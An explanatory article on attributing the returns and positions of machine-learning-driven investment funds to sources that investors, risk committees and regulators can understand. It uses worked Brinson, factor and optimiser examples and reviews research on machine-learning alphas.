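# Explaining machine-learning-driven portfolio positions to investors and overseers

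## Who must account for a model's positions, and what they ask

Quantitative funds use statistical models to estimate how each of several hundred or several thousand securities will perform, and they trade on those estimates. People wrote the rules for older models, but machine-learning models derive their rules from past data. Morningstar's 2026 study *AI in Active Fund Management* reports that quantitative investors have used machine learning for over two decades. Fund managers must account for their holdings to the clients who own them, to committees inside their own firms and to regulators. This is harder when nobody at the firm picked a holding in the ordinary sense.

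### From data to return

An imaginary fund of €1 billion invests in large European companies, one of which makes industrial pumps. The fund has a benchmark, an index whose return the manager tries to beat, and the pump maker accounts for 0.4% of that index. *From Deep Learning to LLMs*, a survey of the field by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), divides the investment process into data processing, prediction, portfolio optimisation and order execution.

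The data are share prices, trading volumes and company accounts, and sometimes news text or satellite images. Staff clean the data, fill gaps and turn the data into features. A feature is one input to the model, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio (its share price divided by its yearly profit per share) or its return over the past month.

The model uses the features to produce a forecast, an estimate of how a security will perform, usually relative to others. It forecasts that the pump maker's shares will beat the benchmark by 1.5% over the next month. Some models also forecast volatility, which is how widely returns vary around their average, measured in practice by their standard deviation.

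The fund uses an optimiser to turn forecasts into positions. This program combines the forecasts for all the securities with estimates of risk, trading costs and the firm's limits, and calculates a weight for each security, meaning its share of the fund's money. The usual aim is the highest expected return for the risk taken. A common measure of this is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by volatility. A fund that earns 8% a year on average while cash pays 3%, with a volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The optimiser gives the pump maker a weight of 1.4%, one percentage point more than its weight in the benchmark.

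The fund already has 0.9% of its money in the company, so it must buy another 0.5%, or €5 million of shares. An order of that size can push the price up, so an execution program splits it into smaller orders and spreads them over time.

Over the following month, the pump maker's shares rise 6% and the benchmark rises 2%. The fund's active return is its own return minus the benchmark's. The pump maker contributes roughly its extra weight times its extra return, which is 1% of the fund times 4%, or 0.04% of the fund (€400,000). Meanwhile, risk staff monitor the whole portfolio's exposures and may tighten the optimiser's limits for the next round.

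Some systems choose positions without first making a forecast. *QuantBench* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a platform for testing investment models, calls this end-to-end modelling and defines its input as features and its output as a position. Developers train such a model directly on the investor's objective, so they have no forecast for the pump maker to show anyone who later asks for one.

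### Why a learned model is harder to explain

Positions chosen by a rule such as "buy cheap shares" are easier to explain than those chosen by a machine-learning model. A firm following this rule ranks companies by price-to-earnings ratio and buys the lowest fifth. Anyone with a calculator can check whether a given company qualifies and at what price it would stop qualifying, and the firm buys every company on the list for the same reason.

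Training adjusts a large set of internal numbers in a model until its forecasts fit past returns reasonably well, so nobody writes down the rule the model follows. These models use many features. The QuantBench platform has 21 from company accounts alone, besides several standard sets of price and volume indicators. The features also interact, so a low price-to-earnings ratio might raise the forecast for a company whose trading volume is growing and lower it for one whose debts are growing. In that case, "the model buys cheap shares" would be only partly true.

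Wang and colleagues found that models degrade quickly as markets shift, which is a reason to update them often. They also found that combining several models helps against overfitting, or mistaking noise in old data for a pattern. Both practices are sensible, but they make a model's positions harder to explain. An explanation that held in March may be wrong by June, and the forecast may average several models that weigh the same features differently.

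*Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, describes two approaches to explaining a model, ante-hoc and post-hoc. An ante-hoc model is simple enough to read directly, such as a linear regression, a short decision tree, or a list of rules. Post-hoc methods leave a complex model as it is and try to explain its output afterwards. Shapley values, for instance, divide a forecast among the features behind it.

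Whether a manager gives up returns by insisting on a readable model is disputed. Dan Philps, a quantitative investor, argues in CFA Institute's *Machine Learning* (2021) that the loss is small for stock selection, and reports that his own rule-learning system does almost as well as the far more complex models he has tried. However, he is assessing a system he developed, and even by his account it does not quite match the complex models. QuantBench partly supports him, finding that deep neural networks fitted their training targets better than tree-based models did but did not necessarily earn more. But the tree-based models in such tests combine a great many trees, so nobody can read them directly either. The results therefore show that the most complex model is not always the best, but they do not show that a readable one is as good.

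Paul O'Brien, a reader of Philps's article, raised a more basic objection. He asked why a machine should meet a higher standard than a human manager, who can always give a reason for a decision, though nobody can verify that it was the real one. Philps answered that the crucial test is whether, when things go wrong, the explanation is enough for stakeholders to understand why. The test is practical, but its result depends on the audience, and a false explanation could pass it.

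Regulators have no agreed definition of explainability, according to *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A full printout of a model's equations might meet the US definition but would not meet the British one.

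### Four questions that sound like one

"Why did the fund own that?" can be a question about what earned the return, about why the fund holds the position, about why the model made its forecast, or about whether the firm followed the process it had approved. People run these together all the time, and a good answer to any of them tends to sound like an answer to the rest. Suppose the pump maker's file looks like this at the end of its good month:

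| Question | Answer for the pump maker |
|---|---|
| What earned the return? | Cheap industrial shares rose 5% as a group. Of the four points by which the company beat the benchmark, three came from the group and one from the company itself. |
| Why does the fund hold 1.4%? | The forecast was good but not outstanding. The fund had fallen below its minimum for industrial companies, and these shares cost little to trade. |
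| Why did the model forecast 1.5%? | Mainly because trading volume had risen after the last set of results. The low price-to-earnings ratio added almost nothing. |
| Did the firm follow its process? | No. A data file arrived late, and an analyst reran the model on the previous day's file without the required sign-off. |

A client who hears only about the return will wrongly conclude that the fund bought a cheap share because it was cheap. A risk committee that hears only about the forecast will not learn why the weight was 1.4%, when another company with the same forecast might have got no weight because the fund already held plenty of its industry. The breach of process happened in a month that made money, so the return does not reveal it. A log with no breaches is also no evidence that the link between trading volume and later returns is real rather than an accident of the training data.

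Answering each question also requires different evidence. An outsider can work out what earned the return from prices and weights, without seeing the model. Explaining the position requires the optimiser's inputs and limits for that day. Explaining the forecast requires the version of the model then running and the data it received. Explaining the process requires the record of approvals, reruns and overrides (human decisions to change or block what the model chose). In an end-to-end system, the questions about position and forecast merge because there is only one calculation to explain.

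### Who asks, and what they need

The CFA Institute report sorts the people who need explanations into six groups. Regulators and compliance officers need traceable documentation and a record of who was responsible. Internal auditors compare the automated system with the human reasoning it replaced. Risk teams depend on scenario analysis and stress tests, which estimate how a model would behave in a market crisis. Developers want to find faulty features. Traders and portfolio managers want quick, visual explanations, and retail consumers and investors want a short justification in plain words. Cheryll-Ann Wilson, who wrote the report, describes the portfolio manager's need a little differently in InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable* (2025), as understanding how a model responds when market conditions shift.

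When asking about the pump maker, the client usually starts with the return. The risk committee, the senior staff who oversee the fund's risks and limits, cares most about the position and how much it might lose. Regulators and auditors ask first about the process. The people who work with the model every day care most about the forecast, which the others ask about once something has gone wrong.

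The six audiences leave out an important one, the allocator, which is an institution, such as a pension fund or its adviser, that chooses fund managers. An allocator has to judge a model both before and after investing. The due-diligence questions it asks a manager before investing go much further than a client's "what happened last quarter?" In *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, Mercer, a consultancy that advises allocators, urges them to find out where AI is used in the workflow, so they can learn whether it mainly widens the firm's research or directly shapes what the fund holds, how much of it, and how it trades.

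The report's account of the retail customer also fits funds poorly, because much of it comes from lending. A refused borrower can learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher, and can act on that, but an investor in the pump maker's fund cannot change the company's trading volume. The investor can only stay in the fund or leave, so an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps them decide which to do.

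Even an accurate explanation can be too technical for its audience. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals. One had built a credit-scoring model and showed a business team charts made with SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model predictions. The team was used to regression coefficients and could not follow the charts, so the developer had to rewrite them by hand as a description of which inputs had linear, inverse or more complicated effects. Another interviewee, who certifies AI systems, described explanations that start simple for the end user and get more technical further back along the chain. Most of the twenty came from banks and technology suppliers. An allocator's analysts may well understand such charts better than that business team did, but the trustees of a small pension fund may not.

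### How common this is

Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February 2026. Of these, 55% said they had integrated AI into at least one investment process, 27% were running a pilot and 18% had done neither. Only 6% said they used it for decision-making, compared with 74% for automation and efficiency and 69% for insight and analysis. Mercer's press release, *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026), gives 5% and defines the category more narrowly, as autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. The share using AI for decisions may grow, since 91% planned to use more AI within a year. CFA Institute's *AI in Asset Management* (2026) also describes AI agents that increasingly do the research, build the portfolio and place the trades with limited human intervention.

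Unexplained positions may be a wider problem than the 6% indicates. Generating signals was among the most common uses that managers reported, and a signal of this kind is a forecast or an input to one. A firm might have a model that scores every share, an optimiser that turns the scores into weights, and a portfolio manager who reviews the list of trades before they go out. That firm could honestly tick "insight and analysis", although its positions would be just as hard to explain as those of a firm that ticked "decision-making".

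The 55%, by contrast, is probably too high. Mercer warns that "we use AI" can mean anything from basic automation to models that influence live portfolios. Morningstar searched its own analysts' notes from 2019 to 2026, covering about 3,200 strategies a year, and found meaningful adoption at fewer than 20 firms, most of them long-established quantitative houses. Yet nearly all of the more than 300 firms it reviews claim to use AI in some form. Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* attributes this gap to the lack of a regulatory definition, the marketing value of the label, and firms that pass off simple automation as AI.

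Official documents have the opposite fault and say too little about AI. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, searched 825,000 regulatory and marketing documents from 44,000 funds for *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) and found only 145 funds that described using AI or machine learning to invest. It judged AI to be the main driver of decisions in about 30% of those. ESMA concluded that managers largely leave supporting tools out of such documents, and its sample held few alternative funds, the class that includes hedge funds. The classification also depended on phrasing. ESMA counted AI as the main driver where a fund invested "primarily through" a stock-scoring model that uses AI, but not where machine learning served "to help identify" promising stocks. The pump maker's fund could truthfully use either description, so it could have been classified either way.

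## Splitting returns and risk into known sources

Fund managers usually start by explaining what earned the return, because they can do so without examining the model. Return attribution splits a realised return into parts and credits each to a decision or factor. According to CFA Institute's *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025), a draft for public comment, the purpose of attribution is to explain where a portfolio's return above its benchmark came from, so that people can judge the strategy. The answer depends a good deal on the method. Kniep (2025), writing for the asset manager William Blair in *Comments on Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting*, says calculations can vary widely across the industry.

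### Sectors first: Brinson attribution

Brinson attribution divides the active return between choosing sectors and choosing shares within them. Gary Brinson and his co-authors set out the method in two papers in 1985 and 1986. Confluence, a performance-software company, describes these papers as the foundation for much of the later work.

Suppose a fund holds 70% in technology and 30% in utilities, while its benchmark holds 60% and 40%. Over a year, the benchmark's technology shares return 10% and its utilities 2%. The fund holds a different selection of shares in each sector, which return 12% in technology and 1% in utilities. The benchmark therefore returns 6.8% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%) and the fund 8.7% (0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 1%), so the fund's active return is 1.9%.

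To split the 1.9%, call a sector's benchmark weight w and its benchmark return r, and write Δw and Δr for the amounts by which the fund's weight and return differ from these. The sector contributes w × r to the benchmark and (w + Δw) × (r + Δr) to the fund. Multiplying out the brackets and subtracting w × r leaves:

active return = Δw × r (allocation) + w × Δr (selection) + Δw × Δr (interaction), added up over the sectors

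| Sector | Allocation | Selection | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10% × 10% = +1.0% | 60% × 2% = +1.2% | 10% × 2% = +0.2% |
| Utilities | −10% × 2% = −0.2% | 40% × −1% = −0.4% | −10% × −1% = +0.1% |
| Total | +0.8% | +0.8% | +0.3% |

The fund earned 0.8% by holding more of the stronger sector and 0.8% by picking shares that, on balance, beat their sectors. The other 0.3% came from holding more in technology, where its picks did well, and less in utilities, where they did badly.

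Interaction is hard to explain to a client because nobody at the fund decides on it separately. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, describe a common variant that adds interaction to selection, on the grounds that managers often choose sectors before shares. This would make selection 1.1%. They prefer to split interaction equally, as a Shapley value does, which would give allocation and selection 0.95% each.

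The figures for single sectors also depend on the version of the method. The table follows the 1986 paper and shows a loss of 0.2% for holding less in utilities, even though this was a good decision because utilities were the weaker sector. The 1985 version, by Brinson and Fachler, compares each sector's return with the whole benchmark's 6.8%. Holding less in utilities then earns 0.48% (−10% × (2% − 6.8%)) and holding more in technology earns 0.32%, which gives the same total of 0.8%.

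For a fund run by a machine-learning model, a more serious problem is that nobody may have chosen the sectors. The pump maker's fund forecasts each company separately, and its sector weights result from those forecasts and the optimiser's limits. CFA Institute's draft recommends showing only effects that reflect the investment strategy. For example, currency effects belong in a report only if the firm makes currency decisions. By the same reasoning, a manager whose model does not forecast sectors should not present a 0.8% allocation effect as the result of a decision to favour technology.

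### From sectors to factors

*Signal-wise performance attribution for constrained portfolio optimisation* (2014) points out that Brinson attribution is also difficult to extend to several categories at once. For example, a technology share may also be expensive, small and a recent winner. A factor model can handle all these traits together. MSCI, which sells indexes and risk models, says in *Factor Models at 50* that the first commercial factor model appeared 50 years ago and that MSCI now has more than 70 for equities.

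The model gives each share a score on each factor, typically in standard deviations from the average share. A fund's exposure to a factor is the weighted average of its shares' scores, and its active exposure is that figure minus the benchmark's. A regression across all the shares in the market then estimates each factor's return, meaning what one extra unit of score earned over the period with the other scores held equal. This gives:

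active return = sum of (active exposure × factor return) + specific return

Three factors, momentum, value and size, are enough to split the same 1.9%. Each factor's return is the difference between the returns of two groups of shares: recent winners minus recent losers for momentum, cheap shares minus expensive ones for value, and small companies minus large ones for size.

| Source | Active exposure | Factor return | Contribution |
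|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.5 | 2% | +1.0% |
| Value | −0.3 | −1% | +0.3% |
| Size | −0.2 | 1% | −0.2% |
| All three factors | | | +1.1% |
| Specific return | | | +0.8% |

The fund leaned towards recent winners, which did well, and towards expensive shares, which beat cheap ones. It also leaned towards large companies, which cost it 0.2%. The remaining 0.8% is the specific return.

Selection in the Brinson table was also 0.8%, but the match is a coincidence. If the fund's technology picks did well because they were recent winners, the gain falls under selection in Brinson attribution but under momentum in the factor model.

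### Splitting the risk

The same model splits risk into factor and specific parts. Suppose the factor part of the fund's active return has a volatility of 3% a year and the specific part 4%. The total is less than 7%, because the two parts do not always rise and fall together. If they are uncorrelated, their variances (volatilities squared) add up to 3² + 4² = 25, so the total volatility is √25 = 5%. Specific risk accounts for 16 of the 25, or 64% of the variance.

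Factors therefore supplied 58% of the fund's active return (1.1 of the 1.9 points) but only 36% of its active variance. A client looking at the return would conclude that the fund mostly followed well-known factors, and a risk committee looking at the variance would conclude that it mostly picked individual shares.

The risk figures also show that one good year proves little. With a specific volatility of 4%, a specific return of 0.8% could easily be luck. Researchers usually check this with a t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error, and look for a value of about 2 or more. The standard error here is 4% divided by the square root of the number of years, so a fund with an average specific return of 0.8% a year would need 100 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

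The 3% for factor risk depends on how the factors moved together in the past, and those relationships can change. From June to late July 2025, some of the most sophisticated quantitative hedge funds steadily lost money. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) found unusual correlations among market, profitability, momentum and liquidity factors in that period, and described funds unwinding crowded positions as a plausible cause. When correlations shift like this, exposures that normally offset each other can lose money together, and a risk split based on earlier data would understate the danger.

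### When a model changes its exposures quickly

The split above is holdings-based, because it calculates exposures from the fund's positions. An outsider who cannot see the positions has to use returns-based analysis, which regresses the fund's returns on factor returns over a year or more. The regression coefficients estimate the fund's exposures. Each coefficient is roughly an average over the whole period, so it poorly describes a model that changes its exposures often.

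Suppose momentum earns 0.5% a month for six months and then loses 0.5% a month for six months, with equal random variation in both halves. A model has a momentum exposure of +1 in the first half and −1 in the second, so it earns about 6% from momentum over the year. A regression over the full year gives a momentum exposure of roughly zero because the halves cancel out, so all 6% appears as specific return.

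An analyst with daily holdings would find both exposures and credit the 6% to momentum. That is more accurate, but it could still mislead a client, because a plain momentum fund would have earned nothing that year. Hsu, Kalesnik and Myers (2010) proposed splitting the allocation effect further to separately measure skill at changing allocations, and the same idea works for factors. The fund's average momentum exposure was zero, so the whole 6% came from timing.

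Holdings data are much less useful when funds report them infrequently. *Holding-Based Evaluation upon Actively Managed Stock Mutual Funds in China* (2020) had to assume that funds kept the same asset allocation for three months after each quarterly report. This would be a bad assumption for many machine-learning strategies. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) tested a neural network with an average turnover of 26.7% a day. Even end-of-day holdings omit trade prices and any positions opened and closed within the day. In its draft, CFA Institute notes that attribution may be more accurate over shorter periods and recommends that firms disclose how often they calculate it.

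These weaknesses matter when reading published regressions. *Integrating Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning for Sentiment-Driven Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports that its strategy leaned towards small and fast-growing companies, but that six familiar factors explained only 3–4% of the variation in its returns. The paper presents this as a sign that the strategy may be unique. *Alpha-R1* (2025) tests a strategy that uses a language model to screen trading signals, and regresses its returns on the market index alone. The market explains at most 7% of the variation, which leaves returns of between 32% and 60% a year unexplained, depending on the market tested. Such low explanatory power could come from a model with a new insight, from the momentum-switching model above, or from a model with a steady exposure to a factor that the regression left out.

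### How much of a machine-learning return is familiar

Most academic tests use long-short portfolios, which buy the shares with the best forecasts and sell short those with the worst. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Researchers then usually adjust the portfolio's returns for six factors: the market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum. They call the remaining average return alpha, the academic counterpart of specific return.

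Familiar factors explain little of the return in some of these tests. In *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov trained nine models on up to 320 known predictors of US share returns and tested them on data from 2005–2021. Their best model, a neural network for sequential data, earned 1.39% a month after trading costs, with a six-factor alpha of 1.18%. A similar network earned 1.28%, with an alpha of 1.26%. In *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025), which uses foreign data to predict US share returns, one portfolio earned 0.0557% a day. Its alpha was slightly higher, at 0.0563%, so the familiar factors explain none of its average return.

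However, these results vary widely between models and samples. Only five of the nine models that Azevedo and colleagues tested had a statistically significant alpha, and much of the best networks' lead came from avoiding large losses in 2009. Liang and colleagues tested a neural network and a tree-based model on daily trading from 2006 to 2024. After costs, the alphas were 1.12% and 1.19% a year, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher six-factor alphas, of 0.13% to 0.32% a day, for shares that an AI agent ranked. But its data start only in April 2025, and not all of those alphas are significant.

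Much of the return in a typical test disappears under realistic conditions. Azevedo and colleagues started with a test that ignored trading costs and let the models use predictors before researchers had discovered them. Limiting the models to predictors already published at the time cut the average return by 0.46 percentage points a month. Using only data from 2005 onwards cut it by another 0.34 points, and including trading costs cut it by 0.23. Overall, Sharpe ratios fell by an average of about 57%, with declines ranging from 23% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

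In *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*, Esakia and Goltz (2025) compared models that used six well-known characteristics, such as size, value and momentum, with models that used 94. In a standard academic test, a neural network with all 94 earned 3.63% a month. This fell to 0.79% once they excluded microcaps (the smallest listed companies), removed predictors not yet known at the time and subtracted trading costs. Under the same conditions, a neural network with only the six well-known characteristics earned 0.14%, and a linear model with those six lost 0.07%. Most of the remaining return therefore came from adding the less familiar characteristics.

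Microcaps matter because a fund can put very little money into them before it moves the price. *Machine Learning in Investing* (Swedroe, 2026), which discusses the same study, reports that company size added 0.48% a month in the standard test but reduced returns when microcaps were excluded. Short-term reversal, the tendency of last month's losers to recover, added 0.41% in the standard test and only 0.03% after costs. Swedroe also gives results for portfolios that, like the pump maker's fund, cannot sell short. Under realistic conditions, these beat the market meaningfully, by 0.27% a month, only when they combined a complex model with the full set of characteristics.

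How a test weights its shares can hide the same problem. Equal weighting puts as much money into a small company as into a large one, while value weighting invests in proportion to market value. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, gave a tree-based model more than 18,000 signals built mechanically from company accounts, so that nobody had picked them with hindsight. From 1987 to 2019 it earned 0.95% a month with equal weighting but only 0.40% with value weighting. The same type of model earned 5.14% a month with equal weighting when they trained it on predictors that researchers had already published as successful.

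Value weighting is also an incomplete remedy. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns that it can hide whether a model can predict anything beyond the movements of the largest companies, and recommends reporting results separately by size and liquidity. *Generative AI for Stock Selection* (2026) reports them by size. Its strategies had Sharpe ratios of 0.98 to 1.18 in the largest third of companies and 0.89 to 0.97 in the smallest third, so their performance did not depend on small companies.

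Researchers still disagree about how much survives. *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* found that excluding microcaps and financially distressed companies reduced profits considerably, and trading costs reduced them further. Azevedo and colleagues respond that trading has become much cheaper and that their best models remain profitable. For a fund limited to large companies, the more cautious view seems safer. CXO Advisory's *Robustness of Machine Learning Return Forecasting* summarises a 2023 paper that tested eight models on 153 characteristics. Forecasts for the coming year, applied to large companies in 2001–2020, had six-factor alphas between −3.7% and −0.4%, even before costs. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) tested published predictors one at a time in the top 90% of stocks by market value. The median predictor had earned about 0.07% a month since 2005, also before costs. The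 paper did not test machine-learning combinations of these predictors, which may do better.

### What the client pays for

A client can buy exposure to momentum, value or size cheaply through an index fund, so an active manager's fee is mainly worth paying for the specific return. But specific return is what remains after subtracting the return that the factors explain. The example fund's 0.8% may come from insight or from luck. Some of it may also come from a factor the analyst left out, or from exposures that changed between measurements. If a model has found something new, its profit will appear in this remainder, and attribution will show how large that profit is but not how the model earned it.

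The size of the remainder also depends on which factors the analyst includes. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, re-examined a model by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou that sets how much to invest in the US stock market. The model turns 15 predictors into 12,000 features but trains on only the last 12 months of data. Measured against the market alone, its alpha had a t-statistic of 2.4. Nagel then added a second factor, a simple momentum rule that averages the past year's returns with more weight on recent months and takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile. The alpha fell by about two thirds, and its t-statistic fell to 0.9.

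Nagel traced this to the mathematics of the model. With far more features than months of data, its forecast is a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns, with the most weight on months whose predictors most resemble today's. Predictors such as the dividend-price ratio change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The model therefore follows momentum whether or not momentum is profitable. When Nagel tested it on artificial data in which returns tended to reverse, it still followed momentum and lost money. Kelly and colleagues had noticed that the strategy reduced its investment before recessions, and concluded that the model had learned to do so. Nagel attributes the reductions to an automatic effect, in which positions shrink when the predictors become volatile.

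Alpha Architect (2025) describes a similar case, in which Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues used machine-learning models to choose among 153 factor portfolios. A combination of the models earned 1.08% a month from 1987 to 2021, which common factors could not explain. But factors that have recently done well tend to keep doing well, and once the researchers controlled for this "factor momentum", none of the models had a significant alpha. Similarly, Azevedo and colleagues found that six factors explained little of their best model's return, but that adding the model to portfolios that already combined all the published predictors did not consistently improve them.

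A manager could make returns look more like skill by choosing a short list of factors, which tends to leave a large specific return. CFA Institute offers some protection in its draft by asking firms to keep the same attribution method over time unless a change of strategy justifies a new one, but it does not specify which factors to include.

That list can now include a machine-learning factor. MSCI launched equity factor models with one in 2022. MSCI's *Transparency and Insights into Nonlinear Factor Effects Through Market Regimes* (2026) explains that the factor uses neural networks to predict each share's specific return from its past specific returns and its exposures to 22 ordinary factors. From 2000 to January 2026, a period mostly before the launch, the factor's average return was 2.3 times its volatility. Over the last five years, it was 1.4 times.

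If the example fund had an active exposure of 0.4 to this factor, and the factor returned 1.5%, then 0.6 points of the 0.8% specific return would be reclassified as factor return, leaving 0.2%. The fund's holdings and profits would be the same. The client would learn that most of what had looked original to the fund resembles a signal available from MSCI, which is useful when negotiating fees, but they still wouldn't know why either model ranked those shares highly.

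## Tracing one position from forecast to portfolio weight

Clients reading a list of holdings tend to pick one and ask why the fund holds it. A holding's weight depends on the model's forecast for the company, but also on whether the security offsets the risk of other holdings, what it costs to trade, and limits in the fund's mandate, which is its agreement with the client about how to invest. An answer that cites only a good forecast is therefore often incomplete and sometimes false.

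### The optimiser's formula

Most optimisers solve some version of this problem:

maximise w′α − (λ/2) w′Σw, subject to Aw = b

Here w is the list of weights (or, for a fund with a benchmark, of differences from the benchmark weights) and α is the list of forecasts. The portfolio's expected return, w′α, is the sum of each weight times its forecast. Σ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds each security's estimated variance, and every other cell holds the estimated covariance of a pair, which is their correlation times their two volatilities. The portfolio's variance is w′Σw, and λ sets how much expected return the fund will give up to reduce it. Each row of A describes one limit, and b holds the required values. For example, if long and short positions must cancel, the row is all ones and the required value is zero.

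At the best portfolio, no small change in any weight improves the result. Each security's forecast must therefore equal the risk that a little more of it would add, priced at λ, plus the cost of any limits it presses against. In symbols, α = λΣw + A′μ. Lo and Zhang (2025), in *Performance Attribution for Portfolio Constraints*, rearrange this condition to give the weights:

w = (1/λ) Σ⁻¹(α − A′μ)

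A′ is A with its rows turned into columns, which matches the limits to the securities they affect. The list μ contains a shadow price for each limit, which is the rate at which the quantity being maximised would rise if the fund loosened that limit slightly. A maximum or minimum that the portfolio has not reached has a shadow price of zero, so it cannot explain any weight. Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. It accounts for hedging, so one security's forecast affects the weights of all the securities that tend to move with that security.

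### A short position in a share with a positive forecast

Suppose a fund can buy or sell short the shares of two drinks companies, a brewer and a distiller. Each share has a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.8. The model forecasts a return of 3% over the next year for the brewer and 1% for the distiller. λ is 5, and the long and short positions must sum to zero. The optimiser puts +25% of the fund in the brewer and −25% in the distiller, so the fund sells the distiller short even though the model forecasts a positive return for it.

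Each share's variance is 0.2² = 0.04. With a correlation of 0.8, a position in the other share can hedge away 0.8² = 64% of that variance, leaving 0.0144. The weight due to a share's own forecast is the forecast divided by the product of λ and this remaining variance, which is 3% / (5 × 0.0144) = 41.7% for the brewer and 13.9% for the distiller.

Each of these positions is hedged with an opposite position in the other share, 0.8 times as large. Hedging the brewer requires a 33.3% short position in the distiller, and hedging the distiller requires an 11.1% short position in the brewer. The fund would now hold 30.6% in the brewer and −19.4% in the distiller, a net long position of 11.1%.

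This would breach the limit. The limit's shadow price is 2%, which the formula subtracts from both forecasts. The same steps applied to 2% give 27.8% minus a hedge of 22.2%, so each weight falls by 5.6 percentage points.

| Source of the weight | Brewer | Distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Own forecast | +41.7 | +13.9 |
| Hedging the other share | −11.1 | −33.3 |
| Long and short must cancel | −5.6 | −5.6 |
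| Weight (% of the fund) | +25.0 | −25.0 |

The portfolio is short the distiller because the model forecasts a smaller gain for it than for the brewer, and because the short position cancels most of the risk the two have in common. A client who asks about the position might instead hear that the distiller is losing customers or that its shares are expensive. Either explanation would be false even if the stated fact were true, because neither fact is the reason for the position.

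An investor can infer equally little about the company from the size of the position. If the risk team raised its estimate of the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9, both positions would double to 50% with no change in the forecasts. Landais, Perchet and colleagues (2026), researchers at BNP Paribas Asset Management, warn in *From Black Box to Explainable Portfolio Optimization* that small changes in correlations can cause extremely large changes in allocations.

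### Trading costs and yesterday's portfolio

Trading costs affect the positions through the same formula. Landais and colleagues show that when costs are proportional to trade size, the optimiser in effect subtracts the cost from the forecast of anything it buys and adds it to the forecast of anything it sells. If trading costs 0.2% and the fund starts with no positions, the brewer's forecast falls to 2.8%, the distiller's rises to 1.2%, and the positions shrink from 25% to 20%.

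Now suppose the fund already has 28% in the brewer and −28% in the distiller. Moving to 25% would improve the portfolio by less than the trades would cost, so the optimiser leaves both positions unchanged. It does the same for any starting position between 20% and 30%. Two funds with identical models, forecasts and limits could therefore hold different amounts, and part of the reason a fund holds a position may be that it already held it the day before.

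Some practical rules do not fit the formula. *Signal-wise performance attribution for constrained portfolio optimisation* gives examples such as trading in round lots, a cap on the number of trades and a minimum trade size. A manager can find the effect of such a rule by rerunning the optimiser without it.

### Crediting weights and returns to limits

According to the same paper, Grinold and Easton (1998) were the first to split an optimised portfolio exactly into parts due to the benchmark, the forecasts and the limits. Each part is a portfolio, so an analyst can also calculate its return. If the brewer returns 5% and the distiller 2%, the drinks fund earns 0.75%. The positions due to the forecasts (+30.6% and −19.4%) earn 1.14%, and those due to the limit (−5.6% in each share) lose 0.39%.

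MSCI's *Decomposing the Impact of Portfolio Constraints* (2009) distinguishes between limits that change a portfolio's risk without reducing its return per unit of risk and limits that force it into unwanted bets, which carry risk but earn nothing. A cap on tracking error, the volatility of the active return, is of the first kind. In the model in *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026), the cap's shadow price is the gap between the tracking error the manager would choose and the maximum allowed. If the manager would choose 6% and the cap is 4%, the shadow price is two percentage points and every active position shrinks by a third.

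The drinks fund's limit both scales down the portfolio and adds positions to it. The final portfolio equals 69% of the one the fund would hold without the limit, plus an extra 3.8% in the brewer and −11.5% in the distiller. Together, these extra positions have an expected return of exactly zero but account for 31% of the portfolio's variance. A risk committee therefore could not use the forecasts to explain why the fund holds them.

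Such positions also complicate return attribution. CIO's trade-press article *Real Talk on Performance Attribution* describes work by Sanne De Boer and Vishv Jeet on funds that deliberately lean towards certain factors. They found that limits distort those leanings and add exposure to individual shares, so a standard factor attribution leaves part of the return unexplained. Some of what looks like specific return may therefore come from the mandate rather than from stock-picking.

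On the model's estimates, a binding limit can only make the portfolio worse. In the drinks fund, it costs 0.11% a year after allowing for risk. But *Performance Attribution for Portfolio Constraints* points out that a limit may contain information the forecasts lack. If a client bans coal companies and they then do badly for reasons the model missed, the ban has made money, and crediting the gain to the model would be wrong. The paper therefore reports this effect separately from the ordinary cost of the limit.

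Bruno Durin of the asset manager Capital Fund Management objects to treating limits as separate portfolios. In *Signal-wise performance attribution for constrained portfolio optimisation*, he describes a fund that combines a value signal with a momentum signal and cannot sell short. The loss attributed to the no-shorting rule could be almost as large as the gains attributed to the two signals. If the fund lost money overall, the manager could not tell which signal the rule had hurt more, and so would not know which one to cut.

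Durin's alternative treats a binding limit as extra risk on the positions it restricts, which includes the limit's effect in each signal's contribution. For the distiller, the contributions are +12.5 points from its own forecast and −37.5 from the brewer's, with no separate amount for the limit, and the total is still −25%. Both methods give exact totals, so an exact total doesn't prove that a breakdown is the only right one. A separate line for the limit suits a client who wants to know how much a limit changes the position, while Durin's version suits a manager deciding which signals to keep.

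### What a position report should contain

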